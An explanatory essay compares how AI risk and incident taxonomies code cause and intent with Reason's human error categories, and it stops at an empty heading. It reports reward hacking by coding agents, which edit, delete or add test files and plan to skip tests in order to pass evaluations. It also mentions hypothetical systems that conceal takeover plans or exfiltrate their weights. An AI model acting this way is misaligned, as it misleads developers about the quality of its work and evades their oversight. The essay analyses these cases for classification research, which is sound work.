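# Intent and cause in AI risk and failure taxonomies, compared with human error taxonomies

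## What do AI risk and failure taxonomies classify?

Taxonomies of AI risk and failure classify the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do, the harm it has done, and the ways an AI system can go wrong. Researchers, companies, international bodies and maintainers of public databases write them, mostly so that people can compare and count problems using the same terms. Many have a field for cause, which usually offers a choice between a human and an AI system, and a field for intent, which usually offers "intentional" and "unintentional". Safety science, the study of why accidents happen in places such as aircraft, hospitals and power stations, has classified human conduct along similar lines for decades.

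Two maintenance technicians are working through the same checklist. A phone call interrupts one of them, who loses their place and forgets a step. The other remembers the step but skips it, because the shift ends in ten minutes and the step has never turned up a fault. One coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, has instructions to run a test before it hands in its work, but hands in the work without running the test. Another coding agent runs the test, which fails, and then edits the test so that it passes.

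Suppose a fault gets through in each case, and a clerk has to record the case on a form with two pairs of boxes, "human" or "AI" and "intentional" or "unintentional". The forgetful technician's case is easy to record as human and unintentional. The hurried technician's case is harder, because that technician meant to skip the step but did not mean to let a fault through. The form does not specify whether "intentional" refers to the act or its result, so two careful clerks could tick different boxes and both defend their choice.

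Even the first two boxes are hard to fill in for the agents. "AI" is the obvious answer for the edited test, but "human" is also reasonable, because a developer gave the agent permission to change the test files and may have trained it with a reward for passing tests. Intent is also unclear. The agent that never ran its test may have lost the instruction during a long session, or training may have favoured runs that skipped the test and finished sooner. The finished code would look the same in either case. "Intentional" seems right for the edited test, but it is hard to say what makes it true. Perhaps it is enough that the edit served to make the test pass. Perhaps the agent must also have taken the rule against editing into account, or have aimed to produce faulty software, which seems far-fetched.

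Such agents are plausible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests (small checks on single pieces of code). *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, catalogues shortcuts, including one in which an agent acknowledges a limit on modifying tests and then writes a new file into the test folder. The paper classifies this as tampering. One could argue that adding a file leaves every existing test unchanged, much as a technician might try to excuse a skipped step.

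### Risks, incidents and failure modes

AI risk and failure taxonomies differ in what they classify more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Some classify risks described in existing documents. The largest collection is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Following the Society for Risk Analysis, it counts as an AI risk anything unfortunate that might happen in connection with developing or deploying AI. The project gathered 74 documents, most of them published after 2020, through database searches and experts' suggestions, and extracted 1,725 risks from them.

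Each of those risks is a category or subcategory in someone else's framework. It may be as broad as "Privacy risks" or as narrow as the leaking of sensitive information, and it need not describe something that has happened. The person coding an entry uses its text to work out whom or what its author held responsible. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition, including a heading on governance and regulation whose source never explained how regulation was itself a risk.

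The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written for policymakers, defines risk more strictly, as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The MIT repository records neither, so a large number of entries under a heading shows that many authors included the danger in their frameworks, but not how likely or severe it is.

Other schemes classify incidents, which are events that took place. The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose experts, according to its article *Name it to tame it*, deliberated for more than 18 months over the wording. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, build the OECD's reporting form on it. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development,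 use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain kinds:

- injury or damage to the health of a person or a group;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

The OECD defines a hazard as the same kind of situation, but one that has not yet led to an incident and plausibly could. The two definitions list the same harms and differ only in whether the harm has occurred.

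Under this wording, neither technician's case belongs in the records, because no AI system was involved. The agent that rewrote its test has so far produced at most a hazard. If someone relies on the faulty software and is harmed, the edit becomes the start of an incident. Neither definition mentions intent. "Use" covers both a fraudster's use of a system and a careless employee's, so anyone who wants to separate the two needs another field on the form.

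In practice, collections draw the boundary between incident and hazard in different places. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes near harms as well as harms. Its reviewers decide which reports to admit, and annotators then describe the cases in more detail using several taxonomies. The OECD's monitor uses reports from news outlets. Ezell and colleagues point out that collections that depend on public information mostly lack the private material, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history, that would help explain what went wrong. This matters for an intent field because a news report that an agent deleted a customer's files may not show whether the agent had been instructed to leave them alone.

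Designers and testers instead need to know how a system can fail before it fails in use, so they write taxonomies of failure modes. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents one to help security professionals and engineers at the design stage. This first version drew on interviews with practitioners, early operational experience and threat modelling, in which people work out in advance how an attack might proceed. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a second version, which followed a year later. By then the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weak points, had spent twelve months on agents already in use. This work confirmed some of the first version's predictions, contradicted others, and led the team to add seven failure modes.

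An entry that comes from red teaming is evidence that a determined tester could cause the failure, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. Because the testers play the attacker, a list compiled this way will also be biased toward failures that begin with someone's bad intentions. It is less likely to include an agent that drops a test during ordinary work.

People apply schemes made for one of these uses to another. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the MIT scheme, including its entity and intent fields, among those that annotators apply to recorded incidents. Slattery and colleagues adapted those fields to sort passages of text, whose writers had often said explicitly who was to blame. An annotator who applies them to a crash or a leaked database has to judge who was to blame from press reports.

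### Fields, levels and exclusive categories

In these schemes, a field is a question answered for every case, and a level is one of the permitted answers. The MIT intent field has the levels "intentional", "unintentional" and "other", where the first two depend on whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Slattery and colleagues make the levels of their causal fields mutually exclusive, so each risk has exactly one level for entity and one for intent. They relax this rule for their list of domains, such as privacy or misinformation, because one risk can easily belong to several.

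The OECD form mixes the two designs. Perset and colleagues allow only one choice for the system's autonomy, but they describe the possible links between a system and an incident as "not mutually exclusive" and invite the person reporting to select all that apply. Someone reporting the edited test could tick both "direct cause" and "human error", the second because the developer left the test files open to changes.

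Whether a field allows one selection or several affects what its totals mean. If it allows only one, the shares add up to 100 per cent, and a rise in one share must come with a fall in another. Neither has to be true if it allows several. For example, if reporters select "direct cause" in 70 out of 100 reports and "human error" in 50, at least 20 reports include both, and it would be wrong to conclude that machines cause more incidents than people in a ratio of seven to five. Exclusive fields give totals that are easier to interpret, but they force a choice where the facts may not support one. The hurried technician's case needs two selections because the act was deliberate and the result was unwanted.

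Some researchers don't try to make their categories mutually exclusive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) group dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and warn that the groups overlap and leave gaps. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which involves both misuse and misalignment. They chose the groups to match dangers with remedies, so the overlap does little harm because the developer applies both sets of remedies, but it would be a serious defect in a scheme meant for counting.

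### Agents, misuse, misalignment and reward hacking

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, act on the web or hand parts of the job to other agents. Its tools make its failures more harmful. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until the computer stopped working. A chatbot without tools could only have recommended those changes.

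In cases of misuse, a person has the bad intention. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the intent of the developer. The safety report's nearest term, malicious use, means using something to cause harm intentionally, and its definition doesn't mention a developer. The two terms therefore differ when the developer wants the harm done. If a company builds a system expressly for fraud, for example, that is malicious use but not misuse as Shah and colleagues define it.

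Broadly, a misaligned system pursues ends that its developers or users did not want. The safety report defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By this definition, a system can be misaligned before it has harmed anyone. Shah and colleagues instead define misalignment by conduct, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They apply "knowingly" broadly, including to a model acting on a bias it has learned as a kind of instinct. They even apply it to a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good, although few people would say that a human with that belief knowingly did wrong.

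The edited test is an example of reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) defines as an agent optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. The reward signal is whatever measure developers use to score the system. In programming, it is commonly the share of tests that the code passes. The definition refers only to the designer's intent, so it applies whatever the agent's state of mind.

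That makes it possible to measure reward hacking without settling what the agent meant. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 programming tasks that range from file parsers to operating system kernels, does so with two groups of tests. The agent can see the first group while it works, and the researchers hold back the second. The reward hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = s_val − s_test

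Here s_val is the pass rate on the visible tests and s_test is the pass rate on the hidden ones. An agent that passes all the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) has a similar aim but uses coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and the leading models of 2025 cheated frequently.

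A legitimate solution can also fail held-back tests because it misses an unusual case, and Gabor and colleagues, who also held tests back, found a few examples. They therefore had people review the suspicious runs, which meant considering why the agent had acted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test files in 3.4 per cent of 145 problems, after its code had passed. Gabor and colleagues attributed this to training that had taught the model to clean up after itself, and classed the deletions as "other misaligned behavior". They classed any other change to the test files as reward hacking, including one case in which Gemini altered the testing script although its solution was correct by the original script. The label for the deletions therefore depended on a probable explanation of the agent's behaviour, whereas the act alone was enough to label the change to the script, which turned out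 to be harmless.

Human error taxonomies make similar judgements about people. They grew out of accident investigation, notably in aviation, and psychological research on everyday slips, such as pouring orange juice into coffee. In a slip, a person fails to carry out a plan as intended; in a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. The taxonomies separate both from violations, in which a person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without meaning harm.

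The forgetful technician made an error and the hurried one committed a violation, though neither wanted the fault. A form that records whether the result was intended would group the two cases together, while one that records whether the act was intended would separate them. Do the intent fields in AI schemes record the same kind of intent that separates errors from violations?

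## How does safety science separate errors from violations?

Safety science classifies an unsafe act mainly by what the person meant to do, and treats the wish to cause harm separately. The usual categories come from the British psychologist James Reason and were later used in HFACS, a scheme for coding aviation accidents. *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), a review that questions the term "human error", reports that many specialists learned the field through his models.

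Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he was making tea while his cat howled for food and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the story and gives the working definition he eventually reached. An error occurs when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its goal, and chance is not to blame. A pedestrian knocked down by falling space debris has not made an error, and a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has not played well.

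### Three questions about intention

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution* (2008), turns this idea into a procedure. An investigator works through three questions and stops at the first "no":

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the action was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip (a wrong action) or a lapse (a failure of memory).
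3. Did the actions achieve what the person wanted? If not, the plan was inadequate, and the person made a mistake.

The chapter illustrates the categories with drug doses. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who leaves the dose unchanged, not knowing that such patients need an adjustment.

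A medical chart would rarely contain enough information to tell these cases apart. If the physician had believed that 5 milligrams was the right dose, they would have written what they intended, and the same prescription would be a mistake. The nurse's late dose is a lapse only if the nurse forgot it. A nurse who put it off to finish another job chose to delay it, and may have broken a ward rule.

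Omissions are especially hard to trace, and Reason considers them the most common type of error. A person can leave a step out of the plan, forget it between planning and acting, miss it during the work, or fail to notice its absence in a later check. Interruptions make omissions more likely because people returning to a task often think they got further than they did, as happened to the technician who took a phone call and lost their place in the checklist.

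The amount of harm does not affect the category. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster has made the same type of error as a control room operator who uses the wrong control, although only the operator can contribute to a disaster. Reason warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible result had an equally terrible cause, when it often began with an ordinary slip.

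### Habits, rules and unfamiliar problems

The three questions show whether the plan or its execution failed, but not why. To explain why, Reason drew on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who distinguished three levels of performance. At the skill-based level, people carry out familiar routines with little conscious control and see no problem to solve. At the rule-based level, they notice a problem and apply a solution they already have, such as a checklist. At the knowledge-based level, they have no ready solution and must work one out.

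Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, and mistakes belong to the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. The physician who used the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, because a suitable rule existed but the physician chose the wrong one. The junior doctor, who did not know that anything needed adjusting, made a knowledge-based mistake.

In 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman proposed several types of slip, which Alexander (1998) summarises in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*. In a description error, a person has too vague an idea of the intended action and may, for example, confuse one control knob with another. In a triggering error, an action starts when it should not, fails to start, or happens in the wrong order. In a capture error, a habit takes over, as when a pilot turns to speak to a flight engineer in an aircraft that does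 not carry one.

Reason calls the last type a strong habit intrusion and estimates that it accounts for about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker.

Alexander also applied the categories to reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents. Most of the errors were lapses or mistakes, and relatively few were slips. She attributes this to pilots' tendency to catch their own slips before anything worth reporting happens. The figures therefore reflect which errors go uncaught long enough to cause an incident more than which ones pilots make most often. She left out violations because she was studying how people detect errors, and someone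 who departs from a procedure on purpose already knows it.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

The three questions have no category for what the hurried technician did, which was to skip a step to finish on time. The technician meant to act, did what was planned and got home when the shift ended, so under these questions there was no error. If the technician's goals also included sound equipment, skipping the step counts as a mistake, but that label leaves out that the technician broke a rule deliberately.

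Reason took up this problem after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in 1986. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, describes how errors and violations combined there. An operator's slip took the reactor's power too low. The operators then deliberately departed from safe procedure and shut down one safety system after another to finish testing a generator, which was itself a safety measure.

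In Reason's account, the person who commits a violation usually intends the departure from the rule but not the bad outcome that sometimes follows. Each of the four main categories therefore has a different combination of answers:

| Type of act | Did the action go as planned? | Did the person knowingly depart from a rule? | Did the person mean to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | No | No | No |
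| Mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Violation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reason classifies violations by why people commit them. Routine violations save effort in places where nobody punishes the shortcut or rewards compliance. He compares them to the muddy tracks across the grass in a city park, which show the routes people prefer to walk. In a survey at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used "black books", informal instructions that workers write for themselves and pass on to newcomers.

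Optimising violations serve a personal goal that has little to do with the job, usually excitement. For example, a driver might speed for fun, or a ship's officer might pass close to another vessel to show off.

Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, happen when the rules leave no workable way to do the job. British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But sometimes the coupling was too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so the shunter had to be between the wagons to connect them. An unacceptable number of shunters died each year, and Reason observes that they died because of errors they made while breaking the rule, not because of the violation itself.

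Exceptional violations are rare responses to unusual circumstances. In a case that has occurred several times, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one climbs into a pit and collapses from poisonous gas. The other was trained to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in and collapses too. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Violations*, part of a guide for its accident investigators, adds that exceptional violations often come from "double-binds", in which a person cannot follow one rule without breaking another.

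These types of violation may need different remedies from errors. A reminder may help someone who forgets a step, but it will not help someone who breaks a rule because a coupling is too short. Reason cites a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that compared two explanations of why people break rules. Four factors together accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in violations: whether operators expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work another way, how competent they felt, and how well the work was planned. Supervision and punishment accounted for 20 per cent, and adding them to the four factors raised the total only to 67 per cent. The study covered only one platform, but its result is evidence against the idea that people break rules mainly because discipline is lax.

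### Sabotage and harm that people foresee

Sabotage differs from other violations in that the person wants the damage. Reason's chapter also uses the term "malicious circumvention" and includes acts ranging from teenage vandalism to terrorism, but it does not examine most of them because they have little to do with ordinary work.

The boundary between violations and sabotage is less clear than the definition of sabotage suggests. The U.S. Coast Guard guide follows Reason's *Human Error* (1990) in defining sabotage by the intent to cause damage. Its example is a group of ship's engineers who built a pipe to bypass the equipment that separates oil from waste water, discharging oily water into the sea, because their pay depended on keeping maintenance costs down. The engineers knew that oil would reach the sea, but nothing in the example suggests that they wanted to pollute it. By the guide's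 definition, this looks more like a violation with foreseen harm than sabotage.

This scheme has no category for harm that a person foresees and accepts but does not aim to cause. An investigator will classify the engineers as saboteurs if intending harm only requires knowing about it, but not if it requires having harm as a purpose.

A person can also make trouble on purpose without breaking any rule. Reason gives the example of British railway workers who "worked to rule" during disputes. They insisted on every break they were entitled to, and left trains scattered around the country at the end of the day. He calls this malicious compliance and separates it from sabotage because its aim was disruption, not damage.

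### Cases that fit more than one category

A violation can be a good decision. When fire broke out on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to gather in the accommodation area, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who followed the procedure died. A group of divers ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. Reason calls the divers' act a "correct violation" and the others' obedience "mistaken compliance". He distinguishes twelve varieties of behaviour, including these two, by factors such as whether a good rule, a bad rule or no rule covered the task, and whether the person complied.

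Where no rule exists, those twelve varieties include only correct and mistaken improvisation, which makes sense because there is nothing to violate. *Bending the rules* (2016), which reports on a study in the North Sea, instead links routine violations to poor procedures that people do not follow, situational violations to special situations that the procedures cover badly or not at all, and exceptional violations to situations that no procedure covers. Someone who improvises in an unforeseen emergency would therefore be committing an exceptional violation under the 2016 scheme, but no violation under the scheme with twelve varieties.

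Petrochemical workers said they did not follow formal procedures partly because they did not know the procedures existed, and partly because they preferred to rely on their own skill. By Reason's definition, only the workers who relied on their skill can have committed a violation, because a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, which requires knowing the rule. A worker who did not know the rule may have made a knowledge-based mistake, or no error at all if the job went well. An auditor who compares the work with the manual will find the same departure in both cases.

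An act can fit both categories even when the worker knows the rule. Reason lists failure to apply a good rule as a type of rule-based mistake, then remarks that failing to comply with a standard operating procedure "can be both an error and a violation". Suppose the hurried technician deliberately skipped the step, wrongly believing it was pointless on that model of equipment. Reason calls this combination a "misvention", a blend of "mistaken" and "circumvention", and applies the term to the Chernobyl operators.

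Habit also makes violations harder to separate from errors. According to Reason, workers often break a rule at first because they see no other way to do the job, then find the new way easier and keep it up until it becomes automatic. He considers violations at the skill-based level less deliberate than those at the rule-based level. A technician who chose to skip a step five years ago and has skipped it every day since may no longer be deciding to skip it, and the behaviour then has much in common with a slip.

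Reason used different words for the same disaster. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, calls this "an oversight", whereas the chapter on violations refers to the crew's violations. Both descriptions have some basis. Sailing with the doors open broke shipping regulations, and the crew had probably cut corners before without consequences. But the master did not know the doors were open. The ship's practice was to assume they were shut unless someone reported otherwise, and only two officers were available to supervise three operations. Whether the event was an error or a violation depends on whose act the investigator picks out.

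Some statistics don't separate errors from violations. The same paper reports an analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants, in which "failure to follow procedures" made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems. That category would include both the forgetful technician and the hurried one.

### Evidence from drivers

If errors and violations have different psychological causes, people prone to one should differ in some ways from people prone to the other. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, looked for such differences among 520 drivers. The drivers rated how often they committed various errors and violations on a 50-item list that became the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire. The researchers then used a form of factor analysis to find groups of answers that tended to rise and fall together.

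"Errors and violations on the roads: a real distinction?" (Reason et al., 1990) sorted the behaviour that drivers reported into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, while women reported more of the harmless lapses, though that could mean they were more candid. A single tendency to drive badly would not easily explain these patterns.

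Later surveys mostly supported the original result. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, found the same three types among more than 1,600 drivers. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995), a replication with 135 drivers in Western Australia, also found three groups, but different ones: general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. Young drivers there also reported dangerous errors more often, which does not fit the original result. The Australian sample was small for this kind of analysis, so the larger survey deserves more weight.

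Whether the two scores predict accidents is a harder question. de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as a predictor of accidents*, identified 174 studies that used the questionnaire, and could relate violations to self-reported accidents in 42 samples and errors in 32. The correlations were .13 for violations and .10 for errors, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. de Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, updated the analysis with many more samples:

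| Correlation with | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported accidents | .13 (67 samples, 57,480 people) | .09 (56 samples, 66,028 people) |
| Accidents in official or company records | .04 (7 samples) | −.03 (4 samples) |
| Recorded vehicle speed | .24 (20 samples, 6,353 people) | −.08 (16 samples, 1,086 people) |

A correlation of .13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the differences between drivers. Part of the reason is that accidents are rare, so even a dangerous driver may have none in three years. de Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers to find the highest correlation that a perfect measure of accident risk could reach. With m as the average number of accidents per driver, and on a plausible assumption about how risk varies between people, the limit is:

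r_max = √(m / (m + 1))

Drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents over three years, which limits the correlation to .58. Official records contain about 0.16, which limits it to .37. Longer observation should therefore produce stronger correlations. When the researchers combined four surveys of the same 975 drivers, the correlation with self-reported accidents rose from .14 to .24 for violations and from .11 to .19 for errors.

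Critics suspect that the correlations reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than how they drive. Someone who wants to look good, or who has a poor memory, will report fewer violations and fewer accidents, so the two answers will correlate whatever happened on the road. Af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline (2011), in *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, tested four samples of drivers and found that the questionnaire predicted the accidents that drivers reported but not those on record. Af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, re-analysed the literature and estimated the true correlation between violations and accidents at below .07, very close to zero.

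The rarity of accidents does not fully answer this objection. If rarity alone explained the weaker results with official records, the limits above imply that a correlation of .13 with self-reported accidents should fall to about .08, but the average with official records was .04. Seven samples, some of them small, are not enough to tell whether the rest of the drop is due to biased answers or to chance. Either way, the difference between .13 and .09 is too small to show that violations are much more dangerous than errors.

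The results for speed are better evidence that the distinction is real, because instruments measured the speed and drivers didn't have to recall it. Drivers who reported more violations drove faster, whereas those who reported more errors drove, if anything, slightly slower. Speeding is a typical violation, so the result also suggests that people can report their own deliberate rule-breaking with some accuracy.

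Drivers seem to be worse at describing their errors than their violations. Accident risk drops sharply in the first few years of driving as people become more skilled, yet new drivers' error scores stay roughly the same. de Winter and colleagues suggest that drivers forget their errors or compare themselves with other beginners. People are likelier to remember a violation because they chose to commit it, but they may never notice an error. Error and violation scores also overlap considerably, with a correlation of .52 in one large survey. That could reflect a real link or a habit of giving similar answers to every item.

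All of this evidence compares groups of drivers over months or years, so it gives little help in classifying a single act. In California police records, for example, speeding offences decline with age, as self-reported violations do, but offences involving signs and signals stay about constant after 30. De Winter and colleagues think older drivers often commit these offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and ability to divide attention have declined. The records do not distinguish a driver who misses a red light from one who sees it and drives on.

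Engineers who build machines to work alongside people face the same difficulty. In *OntoPret*, Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) use Reason's categories in a formal vocabulary that lets a machine classify what a person working with it is doing. They consider it crucial that the machine can distinguish a slip from a deliberate violation. But their basic classes are task-oriented behaviour, deviation and deception, so a forgotten step and a deliberately skipped one would both first be classed as deviations. To separate them, the machine would have to infer what the worker meant to do.

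## How does the MIT causal taxonomy code entity and intent?

The MIT causal taxonomy codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The taxonomy is part of the AI Risk Repository, and the journal *Patterns* published the repository's current version in 2026. Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of that version's 1,725 risks, giving each risk one level for entity, one for intent and one for timing.

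### The definitions

| Field | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes the risk, including interaction between humans and AI, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
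| | Other | The source does not clearly specify intent |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The source does not clearly specify a time |

"Expected" covers more than "wanted". Under this definition, the ship's engineers polluted the sea intentionally, because they knew where their oily water would go. The hurried technician did not expect a fault, so the fault is unintentional even though the technician deliberately skipped the step. The definition makes clear how to classify foreseen harm, which Reason's categories do not, but it does not distinguish the hurried technician from the forgetful one.

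The coders recorded how each source presents a risk and tried not to guess what its author had in mind. The entity is human if a source blames people for choosing poor training data, and AI if it blames a system for generating harmful content. One source warns that the complex chain of software tools used to build language models could threaten the finished models. Slattery and colleagues give this as an example of the entity category "other", because either people or AI could exploit the tools.

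The examples for intent work the same way. Bias is intentional if someone programs a system to be biased, and unintentional if the system picks it up from incomplete data. Another source warns that a system might infringe people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws. The coders labelled this risk "other" because it could happen on purpose or by accident. They used "other" whenever a risk fitted more than one level of a field, so a source that describes both deliberate and accidental leaks gets the same label as one that never mentions intent.

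Because the coders followed the sources' wording, two descriptions of the same behaviour can fall into different categories. Suppose one framework lists the risk that coding agents will tamper with tests to raise their scores, and another lists the risk that careless reward design will produce agents that tamper with tests. A coder would probably label the first "AI, intentional" and the second "human, unintentional". Both labels would be faithful to their sources, but neither would describe what happens inside an agent.

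### From four causes to two fields

For these fields, Slattery and colleagues looked for an existing scheme to adapt and chose the one in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a computer scientist's paper that appeared in workshop proceedings in 2016. The scheme was simple and well defined, and the paper was the fifth most cited of the documents they had found at the time.

Yampolskiy classifies dangerous AI systems by how they became dangerous. He distinguishes three external causes (on purpose, by mistake and environment) from one internal cause (independently), and divides each by whether the danger arose before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. He considers deliberate malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, partly because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault.

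To apply the scheme to other people's texts, Slattery and colleagues first split Yampolskiy's causes into two fields, one for where the cause lay and one for intent:

| Yampolskiy's cause | One of his examples | Coding of the cause in the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A hacker flips a sign in a system's objective, so that it maximises cancer cases | External, intentional |
| By mistake | A system misinterprets an ambiguous spoken command | External, unintentional |
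| Environment | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a system friendly | External, environmental |
| Independently | A self-improving system passes every test for years while it waits to take over | Internal, unintentional |

The last row looks odd because a system that hides its plans for years seems at least as purposeful as the hacker, yet the trial coding classed everything under "independently" as unintentional. This follows from Yampolskiy's layout, which treats "on purpose" as a type of external cause and so counts the purposes of people outside the system but not the system's own.

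Three authors then tried the two fields on a sample of risks. They found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing, and replaced it with "actor", which could be a human or an AI. They also moved "environmental" out of the intent field, because they had used it only where a risk had no actor. In the next round, they merged leftover levels such as "both" and "ambiguous" into a single "other". Finally, "actor" became "entity" after an outside expert objected that people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors.

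The definition of "intentional" changed too. In the trial it meant that the risk occurred "due to intentional action", while "unintentional" covered unintended consequences, mistakes and side effects. The hurried technician fits both definitions because he acted intentionally but didn't intend the consequence. Two coders complained that the definitions were underspecified, so Slattery and colleagues wrote less circular ones based on whether the outcome was expected. The new definitions removed the overlap because they no longer refer to the act. They also moved some side effects from "unintentional" to "intentional", since people often expect the side effects of what they do.

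The main benefit of separating the fields is that coders can combine any entity with any level of intent. They can record that a source presents an AI system as acting on purpose, a case that had no category of its own in Yampolskiy's layout. Researchers can also count careless humans separately from malicious ones, or compare careless humans with faulty machines.

The MIT scheme mainly loses information about how a system became dangerous. Yampolskiy lists systems that kill people to protect themselves under "by mistake", alongside misaligned goals and undetected bugs, because he classifies how the system became dangerous, and the mistake may be the designers'. The MIT scheme instead codes whose decision or action causes the risk, so a coder would probably label the passage on self-protection "AI, intentional", which would not record the designers' mistake. The scheme also drops the separate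 level for the environment, so the cosmic ray falls under "other" with every ambiguous case.

Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy also assigned each problem to one category. He admits that most of the problems could go in several, and says that he put each where it was most likely to occur.

### What the shares measure

The shares have changed since the first version, which Slattery and colleagues released in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents:

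| Field | Level | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

Between the two versions, the share of coded risks attributed to AI fell from a majority to well under half, because the repository added 31 documents that cover somewhat different risks. The shares measure what risk frameworks focus on, so the drop doesn't show that AI systems became safer or people more dangerous. Measuring how often people or machines cause harm would require records of events. The AI Incident Database applies the same fields to such records.

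Even as a measure of attention, the shares weight some authors more than others, because each category in a framework counts as one risk. An author who divides misuse into 30 types has 30 times the influence of one who covers it under a single heading. The number of categories can differ greatly between frameworks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), 13 frameworks added in December 2024 brought in about 300 categories, while nine added the following April brought in about 600.

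Most frameworks discuss both entities. Of the 74 documents, 70 present at least one risk as caused by AI and 65 present at least one as caused by humans. The split between 42 and 38 per cent therefore reflects how many separate entries authors give each entity, more than any disagreement over whether people or machines are to blame. The combinations of entity and intent show that the intentional and unintentional entries are largely different risks, so their equal shares don't mean that a typical risk is as likely to be deliberate as accidental.

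### What counts as "AI, intentional"

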